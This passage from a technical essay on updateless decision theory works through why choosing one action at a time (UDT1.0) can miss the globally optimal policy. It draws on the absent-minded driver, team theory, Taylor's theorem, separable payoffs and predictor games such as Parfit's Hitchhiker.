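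The agent can also end up with an even split. Suppose it is 90% confident that it would press X under red and green, and 90% confident that it would press Y under blue and yellow. Under red, pressing X pays only if the agent unexpectedly presses X under both blue and yellow, so X is worth $0.18. Pressing Y requires only one unexpected press, Y under green, so Y is worth $0.81 and the agent presses Y. It presses Y under green for the same reason. Under blue, X is worth $1.62 and Y is worth $0.09, so the agent presses X, and it does the same under yellow. It has done the opposite of what it expected in all four situations, and it still gets nothing because its actions are evenly split.

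If the agent had been completely certain of the split, both buttons would have been worth $0 under every light. Breaking ties in favour of X would then have won it $20 by luck, while doing whatever it expected to do would have won it nothing.

UDT1.0 may not even reach a local optimum. An agent that gives X a one-third chance under three of the lights and an 80% chance under the fourth will press X under the three and Y under the fourth. That policy pays nothing, though changing one action would make it pay $20. UDT1.0 can end up with any of the 16 policies, depending on the probabilities it assigns to its actions. If its beliefs were certain and correct, each action would be a best response to the other three. This would rule out the eight uneven policies, but not pressing Y every time.

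The number of poor local optima doesn't show how hard they are to avoid. Suppose the predictor paid $20 for just one of the 16 policies and nothing for the rest. Eleven of the losing policies would be locally optimal, because each gets at least two answers wrong and correcting one would still pay nothing. But an independent guesser that gave every answer some chance of being right would win, because only the right button would have any expected value in each situation. Pressing Y every time in the original game is harder to escape because changing only one answer loses money.

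### What the argument assumes

The argument works only when payoffs depend on combinations of actions. Suppose instead that the predictor paid $5 for each X and $2.50 for each Y. Always pressing X would still pay $20 and always pressing Y would still pay $10, but X would be better under every light, whatever the agent did under the others. When the total payoff is a sum of separate payoffs for each situation, a locally optimal policy is also globally optimal.

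The failure also requires an agent that treats its actions in other situations as given. Two instances with the same input are in the same situation, so UDT1.0 chooses for both at once. Suppose the driver's two junctions look identical and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. A causal reasoner who expects to turn off at any junction concludes that this must be the first. She also expects that if she drove on, she would turn off at the next one and get nothing, so she turns off here for $1. UDT1.0 compares "turn off whenever I see this" with "drive on whenever I see this", and drives on for $2. If the junctions had different signs, UDT1.0 would again have to guess its action at the second when choosing at the first.

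A disagreement in the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* seems to depend on whether the players receive the same input. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, and each gets $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The post's author said that UDT1.0 can solve this game. Another participant replied that it can do so only by assuming the right correlation between the two players. If Alice and Bob run the same algorithm on the same input, the author is right, because having everyone who receives that input press 2 guarantees each of them $200. If their inputs differ, even just by their names, the algorithm has two outputs to coordinate, and the objection applies.

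UDT1.0's definition doesn't require an agent to treat its other actions as independent of the current one. In the game with four lights, as in the coin game, the agent gets the larger prize if it thinks its other answers are equally likely to match this one whichever button it presses, as long as that chance is above zero. But suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the other three answers are all X if this one is X, and a 70% chance that they are all Y if this one is Y. Then pressing X has an expected value of $6 and pressing Y has an expected value of $7, so it presses Y. Without the assumption of independence, an agent that expects itself to press Y can avoid the trap, but some correlated beliefs still lead it there.

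## What did economists already know about this gap?

Economists had written about the gap between locally and globally optimal policies long before anyone proposed UDT. They first studied it in organisations whose members want the same thing but know different facts, and later in people who forget.

Jacob Marschak began the theory of teams in the 1950s and later developed it with Roy Radner. Members of a team all receive the same payoff but see different information, and each has to act on what they see. A plan gives every member a rule for turning observations into actions. It is team-optimal if no other plan has a higher expected payoff, and person-by-person optimal if no member could raise the expected payoff by changing only their own rule.

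These correspond to globally and locally optimal policies if each of an agent's situations counts as a separate team member. An employee's rule may cover several possible observations, but only one of them comes up at a time, so she can work out the best response to each separately. An agent facing a predictor can't always do this, because what it would do on tails may change what it gets on heads.

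### When checking one member at a time is enough

In 1962 Radner showed that a person-by-person optimal plan is also team-optimal if no member's action affects what another member sees and the payoff is concave and smooth in the members' actions. Concave means the payoff halfway between any two combinations of actions is at least the average of the payoffs at those two. Smooth means the payoff has no sharp creases. Similarly, on a smooth, rounded hill, a walker who can't climb by going north, south, east or west must be at the top.

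Suppose a chain has two shops in different towns. Each manager sees the ideal price for local customers, which is equally likely to be $8 or $12, independently of the other town. The chain's loss is the sum of the squared differences between each price and its local ideal, plus the squared difference between the two prices. Each manager's best price is the average of the local ideal and the price they expect in the other shop. If their expectations are correct, they charge $9 when the ideal is $8 and $11 when it is $12. This is the only person-by-person optimal plan, and it is also the best plan for the chain.

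Radner's result rules out bad plans only when everyone's expectations are accurate. A manager who thinks the other shop charges $14 on average will charge $11 or $13, which is $2 too much either way. UDT1.0 relies on its beliefs about its other actions, so it could make the same kind of mistake even under Radner's conditions.

Both conditions on the payoff matter. For example, two people could be lifting a table, where their payoff is the height of the lower end minus the difference in height between the ends. This payoff is concave, but it has a crease wherever the table is level. If both people hold the table at knee height, neither can increase the payoff by moving only their own end, but they could increase it by lifting together.

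The coin game fails the other condition. If the agent chooses $20 with probability x on heads and y on tails, its expected payoff is 20xy + 10(1 − x)(1 − y) dollars. This is $20 when both probabilities are 1 and $10 when both are 0, but $7.50 when both are one half. The payoff has two peaks, and an agent at the lower one can't reach the higher one by changing a single probability.

Such valleys are hard to avoid when an agent picks from a fixed list of actions. If the agent randomises independently in each situation and meets each situation at most once, its expected payoff is linear in each situation's probabilities when the others are held fixed. Such a payoff is concave only if it is a sum of separate contributions from each situation. Radner's theorem is therefore much more useful for prices and quantities than for choices between A and B.

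### Forgetting your own move

A team can also serve as a model of one person with a poor memory. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, credit this reading to Isbell (1957), who described a decision-maker as an organisation of agents with the same interests who act at different moments. A player has imperfect recall if, when she acts, she lacks information she once had.

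In one of their examples, someone chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. The best plan is R followed by r, but if she considers one choice at a time, she also has no reason to change from L followed by l. With the coin game's prizes of $20 for R and r, $10 for L and l, and nothing for a mismatch, she can end up with only $10 for the same reason.

A player who remembered her first move would avoid this problem. She would choose r after R and l after L, so her first choice would be between $20 and $10. Piccione and Rubinstein note that with perfect recall, a plan is optimal if no change at a single decision point would improve it, including at points the plan never reaches. With imperfect recall, such a plan may not be optimal. They published this twelve years before Dai proposed UDT, and their forgetful player can fail in this way without a predictor or copies.

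### The absent-minded driver

The same paper introduced a better-known puzzle. A driver in a bar is planning his trip home. He gets 0 if he exits the highway at the first junction, 4 if he exits at the second, and 1 if he drives past both. The junctions look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

If he has to do the same thing every time, exiting gets him 0 and continuing gets him 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is:

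4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The puzzle starts when he reaches a junction and reconsiders. Suppose he can't randomise and plans to continue. He will pass both junctions, so he thinks there is a 50% chance that he is at the second. Exiting seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he expects from continuing. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although he learned nothing unexpected by reaching a junction.

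Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. If he plans to continue with probability 2/3, he reaches the second junction on two thirds of his trips, so at a junction he assigns probability 3/5 to its being the first. If he then chooses a new probability for the rest of the trip, the best one seems to be 1/3. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff at the start is about 1.19, less than the 1.33 he would expect from continuing with probability 2/3.

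Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argued that there is no inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one junction controls only what he does there. He knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other junction, but he can't change his action at a place where he isn't. So he should hold the other action fixed at the planned 2/3 and compare:

- Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
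- Continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

A choice is planning-optimal if it has the highest expected payoff from the start. It is action-optimal if the driver has no reason to depart from it at either junction, given that he expects to follow it at the other. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by the same three economists, repeats that the planning-optimal choice is also action-optimal.

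An action-optimal choice isn't always planning-optimal. In the earlier example with identical junctions, the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 2. Always exiting is action-optimal but gets only 1, less than the 2 from the planning-optimal choice of always continuing.

Continuing with probability 1/4 is also action-optimal here, because the driver is then indifferent at each junction. But its expected payoff is 1 − p + 2p² = 0.875, the lowest of any probability he could choose. Action-optimality doesn't distinguish a maximum from a minimum if the slope of the expected payoff is zero at both.

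Dai wrote about this debate in 2009, in a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Among the drawbacks he listed of the economists' approach was that an action-optimal choice may not be planning-optimal. He asked why they hadn't just had the driver recompute the best plan at each junction and follow it. Months later, he found a similar gap in his own theory.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) quote Aumann and his co-authors as holding that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his actions only at the planning stage, before he sets out. This is close to Soares's test of whether an agent's instances would need to meet beforehand. But Piccione and Rubinstein didn't accept that the driver must treat his other action as fixed. They asked why he should assume that changing his mind now has no bearing on what he does later in identical circumstances.

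### Why identical junctions are easier than numbered copies

UDT1.0's answer to that question matches Piccione and Rubinstein's, because the junctions are identical and one output covers both visits. If the output can be a probability, UDT1.0 compares every probability of continuing and returns 2/3. Unlike Dai's numbered copies, the driver has only one output to choose, so he has no second output to coordinate with it.

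Itzhak Gilboa's version of the driver's problem lies between the two. He treated the driver as two agents, either of whom might have to act first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this game has an extra equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues. If the agent who exits comes first, the payoff is 0, and otherwise it is 4, for an average of 2. The driver can't play this equilibrium because he can't tell his two selves apart. If they were numbered, as Dai's copies are, they could play it, but UDT1.0 would have to guess which of them should exit.

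The earlier theorem about symmetric teams applies to Gilboa's agents, so when both continue with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing alone. But they could raise their expected payoff from 4/3 to 2 if one always exited and the other always continued.

Even with identical junctions, UDT1.0 can fail if randomness enters through the input. In Dai's post, the agent receives a random string at each junction, works out that it should exit on one third of all possible strings, and does so. This requires choosing a policy for all strings at once, but UDT1.0 as Dai defined it would choose only for the string it had received.

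Suppose the agent treats its outputs on different strings as independent and expects to continue on a share p of them. Up to a common factor, exiting on this string is worth 4p and continuing is worth 4 − 2p. If p is 0.7, exiting is worth 2.8 and continuing is worth 2.6. The same calculation applies to every string, so the agent exits on all of them and gets 0. If p is 0.6, it continues on all of them and gets 1. If p is 2/3, the options tie, and a fixed tie-breaker again selects the same action on every string. Dai's solution gets 4/3 because it optimises the whole mapping from strings to actions, whereas this agent chooses each output separately. Dai acknowledged that mismatch the following February.

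### Taylor's theorem

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proved a general version of the link between planning and acting in her post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. In a memoryless environment, the agent remembers nothing from earlier steps, so it acts only on what it observes now. The absent-minded driver fits this description, and so do Newcomb's problem and Counterfactual Mugging if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. "UDT" in the title means choosing the policy with the highest prior expected utility, as UDT1.1 does.

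CDT is causal decision theory. SIA is the self-indication assumption, which weights each location you might be in by how often you would expect to find yourself there with your current observation. The driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first junction once per trip and the second an average of 2/3 times per trip, which gives the probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5 from before.

Taylor's proof looks at what happens if the agent makes a small change to a policy. On some observation, it takes action a slightly more often and action b slightly less often. For a small enough change, the gain in expected utility is proportional to:

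the sum, over all locations with that observation, of (expected number of visits) × (value of a there − value of b there)

The values assume that the agent follows its old policy from then on. A causal agent with SIA beliefs compares a and b in the same way. If the agent sometimes takes b and the sum is positive, it could improve its policy by taking a more often, so the policy wasn't optimal. Every globally optimal policy therefore passes the causal agent's test.

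When the driver continues with probability p = 2/3, continuing yields 2 more than exiting at the first junction and 3 less at the second. Weighted by the probability of reaching each junction, these differences sum to 1 × 2 + 2/3 × (−3) = 0, so a small change to p in either direction gains nothing.

The converse fails for two reasons. First, the causal agent holds its action at other visits fixed, even when it would make the same observation there, so always exiting passes the test in the driver's game with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2. Second, the test changes the response to only one observation at a time, so always choosing $10 passes in the coin game. Only the second problem affects UDT1.0.

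Caspar Oesterheld showed in a comment on the post that the best policy also passes a test based on evidential decision theory. In his version, the agent assumes that it will act the same way whenever it makes the same observation, and that the rest of its policy stays fixed. Another commenter replied that if the agent instead had realistic beliefs about what its copies do on other observations, the result would be close to UDT1.0.

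Oesterheld's test needs a different rule of self-location from Taylor's, and mixing them up can lead to a worse choice. Vincent Conitzer gives an example in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). A player wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't tell the awakenings apart. Choosing Left pays 5 on heads. Choosing Right pays 2 per awakening on tails, or 4 in total. Left is the better plan, with an expected payoff of 2.5 against 2 for Right.

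An evidential reasoner may give heads a probability of 1/3 because only one awakening in three follows heads. She then values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, so she chooses Right. She has counted the second awakening twice, once in her probabilities and again by assuming that her choice decides both awakenings.

### Finding an equilibrium and finding the best plan

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues built on Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on which beliefs go with which decision theory. They studied causal decision theory paired with beliefs like SIA's, and evidential decision theory paired with a rule that avoids double counting. Under either pairing, a plan with the highest expected payoff is always an equilibrium. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide if the player never meets the same decision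 point twice in one play without noticing.

Their running example contains a trap like UDT1.0's, with two different observations. At one decision point, which the player may reach twice without noticing, she chooses L, C or R. At another she chooses X or Y. If each letter stands for the probability of that action, her expected payoff is 5 × L × R × X + R × Y. If she always chooses R and Y, she gets 1, and changing her behaviour at either point alone would lower her expected payoff. If she chose L and R half the time each and always chose X, she would get 1.25.

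Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether any strategy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. This holds even if the player has two actions at each decision point, never loses track of whether she has been there before, and plays a game only four moves deep. They derived a related result from the known difficulty of finding a team's best joint plan.

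The causal equilibria are exactly the points where no small shift in probabilities would raise the expected payoff to first order. They include local minima of the expected payoff, such as the driver's policy of continuing with probability 1/4, as well as local maxima. Finding a causal equilibrium to high precision is complete for CLS, a class of problems that repeated small improvements will eventually solve, though perhaps slowly.

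Later work extends these equilibria to several players. Games between forgetful players can lack a Nash equilibrium if the players randomise separately at each decision point. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) showed that an equilibrium always exists if each player treats their own actions at other visits as fixed. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same guarantee and counts team games as a form of imperfect recall.

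Choosing one action at a time can fail even when the best plan is easy to compute. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) identifies a new class of games with imperfect recall that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the game. The class extends an older one called A-loss recall, in which players forget only their own past actions. Piccione and Rubinstein's game, in which the player forgets whether she chose L or R, belongs to that older class. Her best plan is easy to compute, but she can still end up with L and l if she chooses each move separately.

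## When does choosing one action at a time still give the best policy?

An agent that acts in only one situation has no other actions to coordinate, so UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 recommend the same action. Several of the best-known problems in this literature are of this kind, and UDT1.0 gets them right.

Choosing one action at a time still gives the best policy in Parfit's Hitchhiker. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the driver asks for $1,000 on arrival and detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Causal and evidential agents would both refuse to pay in the city, so the driver almost always leaves them behind.

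A UDT1.0 agent that has arrived in the city compares two outputs for that one input:

- Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

So UDT1.0 pays the driver even though it can see that it is already safe, because it doesn't update on this and agents that refuse to pay on arrival usually die in the desert. The driver could be much less perceptive and paying would still be the better policy, as long as she is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

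In XOR Blackmail, the right answer is to refuse. If the predictor is perfect, its letter asking for $100 reaches payers only when they have no termites, and refusers only when they do. With a 1% chance of termites and a $10,000 repair bill, the two policies are worth:

- Pay: 0.99 × (−$100) + 0.01 × (−$10,000) = −$199
- Refuse: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × (−$10,000) = −$100

On average, termites cost both kinds of agent $100, and payers lose another $99 to the predictor. If the probability of termites is t, payers lose an extra 100(1 − t) dollars on average, so refusing is better for any t below 1.

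An evidential agent pays the $100 because, given that the letter has arrived, paying would mean that the house is free of termites and refusing would mean that it isn't. A causal agent refuses, as UDT1.0 does, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it has a strange view of what would have happened if it had paid. If it has termites, it believes that the letter would still have come, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. An agent in the same position that follows their own theory believes that the letter would never have come.

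The problem comes from a story by Soares and Fallenstein in which the stakes are much larger. A trading agent assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher sends it a message on the same terms, asking for $100 million. By the same arithmetic, an agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million. Yudkowsky's LessWrong entry *Termite dilemma* renames the problem because he objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, since the predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to.

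In both problems, a policy has only one entry, because a hitchhiker left in the desert has no choices to make and nobody asks a homeowner without a letter for money. This changes if the hitchhiker could choose to walk to a well in the desert. Let L be the amount he loses by being left behind, given what he would do there. Paying in the city is then worth −990 − 0.01L dollars and refusing is worth −0.99L dollars, so he should pay only if L is above about $1,010. Since L depends on what he would do in the desert, UDT1.0 has to guess that action when deciding whether to pay.

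### When the payoffs add up

UDT1.0 can also be safe when an agent acts in many situations. Suppose we can write the prior expected utility of every policy π like this:

prior expected utility of π = c + f₁(π(o₁)) + f₂(π(o₂)) + … + fₙ(π(oₙ))

Here o₁ to oₙ are the situations, and c is a constant that no action affects. Each f is a number that depends only on the agent's action in one situation. We can call a problem like this separable. To find its best policy, just pick the action with the highest f in each situation. The proof is short:

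1. Let π* be the policy that picks an action with the highest f in every situation.
2. Take any other policy π. In every situation, its action has an f no higher than that of π*'s action.
3. Add up these inequalities and add c to both sides. The prior expected utility of π is no higher than that of π*, so π* is globally optimal.

This can save a lot of work. With ten lights and two buttons there are 1,024 policies, but only 20 values of f.

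In each situation, UDT1.0 calculates c plus the f for the action it is considering plus whatever it expects from all the other terms, rather than calculating f directly. If it expects the same from the other terms whichever action it considers, they add the same amount to every option's total and can't affect its choice, even if its expectations about its other actions are completely wrong. Radner's conditions for teams give less protection against wrong expectations, since a shop manager who is wrong about the other shop still charges the wrong price.

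For choosing one action at a time to give the best policy, the agent's expectations about its actions in other situations have to stay the same from one option to the next. Suppose a predictor adds up two prizes. Under a red light, button X earns $5 and Y earns $4. Under a green light, X earns $20 and Y earns nothing. The problem is separable because each prize depends only on the button pressed under that light, and the best policy is to press X both times for $25. Now suppose the agent thinks it would press X under green with 50% probability if it presses X under red, but with 90% probability if it presses Y under red. On seeing red, it values X at 5 + 0.5 × 20 = $15 and Y at 4 + 0.9 × 20 = $22, so it presses Y. Under green, it presses X whatever it believes about red, because the $20 prize outweighs any effect on the red prize. It earns $24, a dollar less than the best policy, because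 it believed its choices were correlated. In other games, a belief of this kind is what lets the agent coordinate.

Ordinary decisions are often separable. Suppose there are no predictors, and what the agent does in one situation doesn't affect which other situations arise or how well it does in them. Then the f for action a in situation o is the probability of o multiplied by the expected utility of taking a given o. The probability of o is the same for every action, so the action with the highest f is also the one an agent would choose by updating on o. This is why Dai's urn example has the same answer with or without updating.

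A problem that involves predictors can also be separable. In the two-sided version of Counterfactual Mugging, c is $0, and f is $45 for paying and $0 for refusing, whether the coin lands heads or tails. UDT1.0 therefore finds the best policy despite the predictions, because it only needs their effects to add together.

With two situations and two actions in each, there is a quick way to check whether a problem is separable. Add the value of the policy that takes the first action both times to the value of the one that takes the second action both times. Then add up the values of the two mixed policies. In a separable problem, each total contains every f exactly once and c twice, so the totals are equal. The reverse also holds: if they are equal, the problem is separable. For games with two situations from earlier, the results are:

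| Game | Same action in both situations | Different actions | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided mugging | $90 + $0 = $90 | $45 + $45 = $90 | Yes |
| Coin game ($10 or $20) | $20 + $10 = $30 | $0 + $0 = $0 | No |
| Predictor that doesn't know the mathematical fact O | 1 + 0 = 1 | −99 − 100 = −199 | No |
| Alice and Bob, obeying or disobeying different instructions | $500 + $0 = $500 | $100 + $100 = $200 | No |

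UDT1.0 can fail in the coin game and in the game about O, but it finds the best policy for Alice and Bob if it uses probabilities and treats their choices as independent. Their game isn't separable, because how much each of them gains by obeying depends on whether the other obeys. But obeying is always the better choice, since it gains each of them $400 if the other obeys and $100 if the other doesn't.

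So separability is sufficient but not necessary. It is enough for each situation to have one action that is best whatever the agent would do in the others. We can start with any policy and switch to these actions one situation at a time. No switch lowers the prior expected utility, so the final policy is at least as good as any we could have started with.

The transparent Newcomb problem is another example. When the agent sees a full box B, leaving box A is better than taking both boxes by $979,990 if the agent would also leave box A on seeing an empty box B, and by $979,010 if it would take box A then. This $980 difference makes the problem non-separable but is far too small to change the choice. UDT1.0 would leave box A on seeing a full box B even if it had strange beliefs about correlation, because the worst policy that leaves box A in that situation is worth $990,000, while the best policy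 that takes both boxes is worth $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this choice precisely equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, and paying her is also better by $979,010. The figures match because a stranded hitchhiker keeps his $1,000, and an agent that takes box A when box B is empty also gets $1,000. Unlike the stranded hitchhiker, though, an agent facing an empty box still has a decision to make.

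### What goes wrong in Dai's game

Dai's two numbered copies get $10 each if they choose different options. Let p be the probability that copy 1 chooses A, and r the probability that copy 2 does. If they randomise independently, their expected total payoff in dollars is:

20[p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)] = 20p + 20r − 40pr

Without the last term, the total would be separable, and both copies should choose A. But the last term multiplies the two probabilities together, so it can't be split into a part for each copy. Each percentage point that copy 1 adds to p changes the total by (20 − 40r)/100 dollars, which is a gain if copy 2 is more likely to choose B and a loss if copy 2 is more likely to choose A.

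If both probabilities are one half, neither copy can change the total on its own. It stays at $10 for every value of p as long as r is one half, and the same is true the other way round. In calculus terms this is a stationary point, where the slope is zero in both directions. That is often how people look for a maximum, but this isn't one, as we can see by changing both probabilities together:

| Copy 1 chooses A | Copy 2 chooses A | Expected total |
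|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $10.00 |
| 60% | 60% | $9.60 |
| 60% | 40% | $10.40 |
| 100% | 0% | $20.00 |

The point is a saddle, like the top of a mountain pass. If the copies change their probabilities in the same direction, the total falls, and if they change them in opposite directions, it rises, to as high as $20. A smooth, concave payoff of the kind Radner required can't have a saddle.

At the saddle, UDT1.0's two options tie, and nothing in its calculation shows that the copies could do better by moving apart.

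### Locally affine environments

One LessWrong writer, looking for a class of problems that suits UDT1.0, started with the agent's observations instead of its payoffs. Here, an environment takes the history so far and the agent's whole policy, and gives a probability for each possible next observation. An agent with many possible situations has a huge number of policies for these probabilities to depend on. The writer proposed a simpler kind of environment, in which the probabilities depend linearly on the policy.

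A function is affine if it is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. An environment is locally affine if, after every history, the probability of each next observation is an affine function of the agent's action probabilities in all its situations. Parfit's Hitchhiker can be put in this form. If the agent pays on arrival with probability p, and the driver's error rates stay the same, the chance of a lift is 0.01 + 0.98p. Raising p by 10 percentage points raises the chance of a lift by 9.8 points, whatever the initial value of p and whatever the agent would do in other situations.

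In a strong locally affine environment, these formulas always give probabilities between 0 and 1. The weaker version only requires the numbers to add up to 1, so for some policies they may fall below 0 or above 1. Near any given policy, a smooth curve is close to a straight line, so the weaker version can approximate a more complicated environment as long as the policy doesn't change much.

If expected utility is affine in the action probabilities, the problem is separable, because a weighted sum has a separate term for each situation. A locally affine environment doesn't guarantee this, because the probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If two of those probabilities depend on the policy, their product is curved or contains an interaction between action probabilities, even though each is affine on its own.

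This happens in Parfit's Hitchhiker if the agent can randomise. It loses $1,000 only if it gets a lift, which has probability 0.01 + 0.98p, and then pays, which has probability p. The product contains p². Altogether, the expected utility in dollars is:

−990,000 + 979,990p − 980p²

Expected utility curves only slightly here, so it still rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, and the agent should always pay.

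### The Surprise Game

The curve does matter in the same writer's Surprise Game. An agent can take a safe reward worth 0.5 or fight a monster for resources. If it fights, it wins and gets 1 if the monster is unprepared, and gets 0 otherwise. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability p that the agent fights.

The agent takes the safe reward with probability 1 − p, and it fights an unprepared monster with probability p(1 − p). Its expected utility is therefore:

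0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The slope of this curve is 0.5 − 2p, which is zero at p = 1/4. The agent does best by fighting a quarter of the time, and its expected utility is then 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.0625 = 9/16. The environment is locally affine, since the chances of a fight and of a prepared monster both change linearly with p. But expected utility does not change linearly, because winning requires the agent to fight and the monster to be unprepared.

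The writer took this to show that local affineness isn't enough to make UDT1.0 optimal. That is true of more complicated games, but UDT1.0 has no coordination problem in this one. There is only one situation, so prior expected utility is a single function f, which is allowed to curve. The result depends on whether the agent can randomise. If UDT1.0 can return a probability, it compares all possible probabilities and returns 1/4, as UDT1.1 does. If it has to return a definite action, never fighting is worth 1/2 and always fighting is worth 0, so both versions take the safe reward.

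*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems like this, where rewards depend directly on the agent's policy. One motivating example is a self-driving car known to be timid, which other drivers may cut off more often. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a standard model in which rewards depend only on states and actions, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but this may not hold when rewards depend on the policy. The paper gives a version of Death in Damascus in which Death predicts the agent's policy and the agent survives only by being in a different city. If surviving is worth 10 and the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, its expected reward is 20p(1 − p). This is 0 if the agent always goes to the same city and 5 if it tosses a fair coin.

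In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and that box holds 10 with the same probability. The other box holds 5. The expected reward is 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p, which rises linearly with p, so always taking only the opaque box is best and the agent doesn't need to randomise.

Some learners estimate how good each action is under their current policy and then move towards the better ones. Under mild conditions, such a learner can provably settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given that policy. In a version of Newcomb's problem where taking one box gets it 10 and taking both gets it 5, it can settle only on taking both. By the same test, a learner in the Surprise Game could settle only on fighting half the time. A fight is then worth 1/2, the same as the safe reward, so the learner gains nothing from having the option to fight.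 UDT1.0 does better in both problems because it takes into account that a different output would also change the prediction.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Its agent works on problems without states, where a policy is a single set of action probabilities, so choosing one output is the same as choosing a policy.

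With two situations, a game like the Surprise Game can defeat UDT1.0 even if the agent never randomises. Suppose the agent sees a red or a green light, each half the time, and the monster prepares with the probability that the agent would have fought under the *other* light. If the agent fights with probability p under red and g under green, its expected utility is:

0.5 + 0.25p + 0.25g − pg

The best policy, worth 3/4, is to fight under one light and take the safe reward under the other. Fighting under neither is worth 1/2, and fighting under both is worth 0. The environment is still locally affine, but the term pg makes the effect of the choice in each situation depend on the choice in the other, as in Dai's game.

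Under red, a UDT1.0 agent that treats its two actions as independent will fight if it thinks the chance of fighting under green is below 1/4. If it assigns a 10% chance to fighting under each light, it fights under both and gets nothing. If it assigns 50% to each, it never fights and gets 1/2. If the agent had to use the same probability of fighting under both lights, the formula for its expected payoff would be the same as in the original game, and the best it could do would be 9/16.

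The original game can cause the same problem if the agent's randomness arrives as part of its input, as it did for Dai's absent-minded driver. Suppose the agent receives one of four equally likely strings, and the monster can predict how many of them would make the agent fight but doesn't know which one the agent received. Fighting on exactly one string gives the agent 9/16. But there are now four situations instead of one, and UDT1.0 chooses only for the string it received. If it thinks each of the other three strings has less than a 1/6 chance of making it fight, it fights on this one. The same reasoning applies to every string, so it always fights, the monster is always prepared, and the agent gets nothing. If it thinks the chance is above 1/6, it never fights and gets 1/2.

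## Can reasoning about logical correlation rescue UDT1.0?

In most of the games so far, UDT1.0 would have found the best policy if it had held the right beliefs about its other instances. It might get these beliefs from the fact that every instance runs the same algorithm. If the agent supposes that the algorithm returns some output in one situation, it should learn something about what the algorithm returns in the others. Dai relied on this when he expected separate choices to form a good policy.

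### What one output reveals about another

If two instances have the same input, the inference is exact, because the algorithm returns the same output for both. If their inputs differ, the agent has to think about *why* the algorithm would return a given output. In the coin game, suppose it returns "$20" on heads. The likely reason is that $20 is more than $10, which is equally true on tails, so the agent should expect the instance that sees tails to choose $20 as well. If the algorithm returned "$10" on heads, whatever caused it to choose the smaller prize would probably make it do the same on tails. An agent that reasons like this expects the two choices to match either way, so it chooses $20.

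A commenter on LessWrong defended UDT1.0 with a similar inference. While the agent works out an action's consequences, it assumes that this action has the highest expected utility. It can then predict that a very similar agent facing the same decision will choose the same action. After making this prediction, it drops the assumption and calculates the utility. Someone asked why an agent that already "knows" an action is best would still predict its consequences. The commenter replied that this might be treating the procedure too much like a person, since none of its steps would make it skip the prediction.

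In Dai's game, where the two copies get $20 between them for choosing different options, the agent has much less to reason from. A and B are equally good, so if the algorithm returns A on input 1, the reason is probably some quirk of the code, such as a preference for whatever comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 has the same quirk, so the more an agent learns about the shared code from its own output, the more confident it should be that the copies will match and get nothing.

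Such confidence can cost the agent money even when there is a single best policy. Suppose the copies get $30 between them if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, $20 for the reverse, and nothing if they match. If each copy is certain that the other will match it, both options are worth $0 to each copy, so their shared tie-breaker picks A for both and they get nothing. Suppose instead that each copy is only 99% sure of a match, whichever option it takes. Copy 1 then values A at 30 cents and B at 20 cents, while copy 2 values B at 30 cents and A at 20 cents. They choose differently and get $30, even though both considered this outcome very unlikely.

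Whether a game rewards matching also depends on what the options are called. If we swap the names of copy 2's options, the same game pays $30 when both copies say A and $20 when both say B. An agent that is certain of a match now values A at $30 and B at $20, so both copies say A and get the larger prize. Certainty of a match therefore helps only when the options are named so that matching pays. A commenter on Dai's post made the related point that people tend to treat the two players' options in the Prisoner's Dilemma as the same option because both are called "Cooperate".

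### Nesov's objection to the symmetry

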